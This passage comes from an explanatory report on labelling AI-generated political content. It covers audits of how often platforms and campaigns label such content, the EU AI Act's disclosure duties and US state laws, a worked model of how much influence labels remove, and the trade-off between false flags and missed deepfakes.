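Platforms also remove marks when they process an upload. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts where they could and found that most of the original marks were gone, although Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still read their own companies' marks. An earlier Washington Post test, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, found that none of the platforms it covered kept the Content Credentials on a video. A viewer who saves a labelled clip and posts it elsewhere can therefore remove the record of its origin without meaning to.

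### How much platforms and campaigns label

Several groups have measured how much AI content is labelled. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, ran two rounds of test posts and describes the second in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined posts that were already circulating.

| Audit | Date | What it checked | Share labelled |
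|---|---|---|---|
| *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* | June 2025 | AI content on TikTok, two samples | 42%, then 59% |
| Indicator | October 2025 | 516 test posts on five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator | March 2026 | Over 200 AI items on five platforms | From 14% (Instagram) to 67% (LinkedIn and Pinterest) |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues | September 2026 | 59 test uploads on four platforms | 61% |
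| Rijsbosch and colleagues | August 2026 | 43 deepfakes found through searches on risky topics | 33% |

Labelling of test posts seems to be improving quickly. In March, Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In September, it labelled all five files made with the same three companies' tools, though five is a very small sample.

The last row of the table matters most for elections, and its result is much less encouraging. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched for words such as "war", "flood" and "trump" and had experts examine a random sample of the posts. Of the 43 deepfakes they identified, 14 had a platform label. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. The experts counted only fakes with clear signs of manipulation, so they probably missed the most convincing ones. Test uploads also overstate how well platforms label posts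 in circulation, because test files come straight from the AI tool with their marks intact, whereas a circulating post may have passed through several apps.

Viewers may not see the label even when a post has one. In the full collection of 10,722 posts, 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible. The rest were in the post's description, which people have to open.

Platforms can also limit a fake's reach by removing it or making it less visible. They must report moderation decisions to a public European database, and *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) counted 153 million reports filed under synthetic media up to April 2026. Most recorded a removal or a reduction in visibility, and only about 1.42 million, or 0.9%, recorded a label. This percentage is not a reliable estimate of how much AI content platforms label, because they file these reports inconsistently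 and may have acted for reasons unrelated to AI.

Campaigns could label their own AI-made ads, but most do not. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), released in September, covered 164 ads and found that 69% had no AI disclaimer. Those ads accounted for 78% of the spending, so voters probably saw disclaimers less often than the count of ads suggests. The real disclosure rate may be even lower, because the researchers found some ads by searching for AI disclaimers, which makes disclosed ads easier to find. The October update counted 220 AI-made campaign videos, and according to Rogelberg, over 70% of them had no disclosure.

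### Disclosure duties in December 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks on what their systems produce. Anyone who uses such a system to make a deepfake must visibly disclose it. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, these duties have applied since 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. Their audit took place during the grace period, so the results do not show what the rules achieve in full force.

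The disclosure duty has large gaps. It exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, which could cover a supporter who posts a fake of an opponent from home. The European Commission's July 2026 guidelines also limit the term "deepfake" to realistic content about things that exist or plausibly could. Obviously fictional content would therefore mostly fall outside the duty. Much political AI content is of this kind, including nearly four-fifths of the deepfakes that Wack and colleagues collected in 2024.

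Article 50 does not require platforms to label what their users post. The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections. It lists prominent labels as one way to do this but does not require them.

The United States has no federal rule on AI in political ads. By June 2026 more than 30 states, including New Mexico and Mississippi, had passed laws on it, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, a guide from the law firm Wiley. The most common requirement in the guide is a disclaimer. Courts have rejected some of the more ambitious laws. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws, one that required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content and one that restricted people from distributing it near an election. The rulings left other states' disclaimer laws in place.

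Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, an Associated Press report, found that ads without disclosures remained common despite these laws. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the patchwork of state rules. They help run the Wesleyan count and are well placed to judge, but a patchwork cannot explain why a campaign would ignore a law that does apply to it.

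### The combined effect of coverage and labels

The effect of labelling on the public depends on how many exposures carry a label and on how much each label does. If c is the share of exposures with a label and r is the share of a fake's influence that a label removes, then

remaining influence = 1 − c × r

Suppose 30% of exposures carry a label, which is close to what the audits of deepfakes and campaign ads found. Suppose also that a label removes 63% of the influence, as the specific warning did in the bribe-video experiment. Then

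1 − 0.30 × 0.63 = 0.811

About 81% of the influence remains.

| Exposures labelled | Influence each label removes | Influence remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 81% |
| 30% | 20% | 94% |
| 30% | 100% | 70% |
| 60% | 63% | 62% |
| 100% | 63% | 37% |

From this starting point, doubling coverage would do more good than inventing a perfect label.

The estimate that 81% of the influence remains is probably too low. The 63% reduction comes from an experiment in which viewers saw a full-screen warning before the video, while most platform labels are small and state only that AI was involved. Such labels might remove far less of the influence, so the table also includes 20%, an invented figure. The 63% is also imprecise, and the experiment's confidence interval would put the remaining influence anywhere from 73% to 90%, even with coverage fixed at 30%.

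The formula also gives every exposure equal influence and leaves out any effect of labels on how people see unlabelled fakes. If the absence of a label made the other 70% of exposures 5% more persuasive, the total would rise from 81% to about 85%. The formula also leaves out viewers who spot a fake unaided and fakes that a platform removes or hides, which would lower the total.

The 30% is probably the largest source of uncertainty, because the audits counted posts or ads and the formula uses views. The deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found had a median of 160,000 views but an average of 8 million, so a few posts received most of the views. The labelled share of views could be much higher or lower than a third, depending on whether those few posts had labels.

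### Labels that arrive late

A post that eventually gets a label may have had most of its audience already. Suppose half of a video's views come in the first six hours, half of the remainder in the next six, and so on. A label added after 12 hours then appears on only a quarter of the views. If platforms label 30% of fakes, but always with that delay, the calculation becomes

1 − 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.63 ≈ 0.95

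and 95% of the influence remains.

A 12-hour delay is realistic, since the false bulletin about Catherine Connolly stayed on Facebook for about that long. The September upload test checked for labels after 24 hours, when 94% of the viewing in this example would be over. Many of the labels it found may have appeared immediately, because platforms can label a file using its provenance data as soon as it is uploaded, but the test did not record when they appeared.

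Platforms could notify everyone who watched the video before it was labelled. The notice would be a correction rather than a warning, and it could protect votes only if it arrived before the polls closed.

### Real videos flagged as fake

Platforms could catch more fakes by flagging anything slightly suspicious, but they would then flag more genuine footage too. Lewis and colleagues set out the problem with Bayes' rule. If f is the share of videos that are fake, d the share of fakes that get flagged and a the share of real videos that get flagged, then the chance that a flagged video really is fake is

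d × f / (d × f + a × (1 − f))

In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, twenty human reviewers labelled 60.3% of the generated videos and 22.8% of the real ones as fake. If 5% of the videos in a feed were fake, only about 12% of the videos that such reviewers labelled as fake would actually be fake. This assumes that people judge videos the same way when fakes are rare, and Groh and colleagues found that the proportion of fakes made little difference to accuracy.

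The image detector from the Canadian study would do far better, with 84% of its flags correct. But it wrongly flags 0.8% of real images, so among a million images it would still label 7,600 real ones as fake. If only 1% of the images were fake, half of its flags would be wrong.

These errors are harmful because people believe them. In the bribe experiment, a false warning made a genuine confession noticeably less damning. A mistaken label on a real recording also helps the politician in it dismiss the evidence as fake.

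How cautiously a platform should label depends on how it weighs false labels against missed fakes. If discrediting a genuine recording does four times as much harm as a correct label prevents, a label is worth adding only when the chance that the item is fake exceeds 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%. On average, the image detector's flags would exceed that threshold if 5% of images were fake, but not if 1% were. Provenance marks would usually exceed it at either rate. YouTube's policy reflects this difference by letting creators remove labels added by its detection system, but not those based on more reliable signals.
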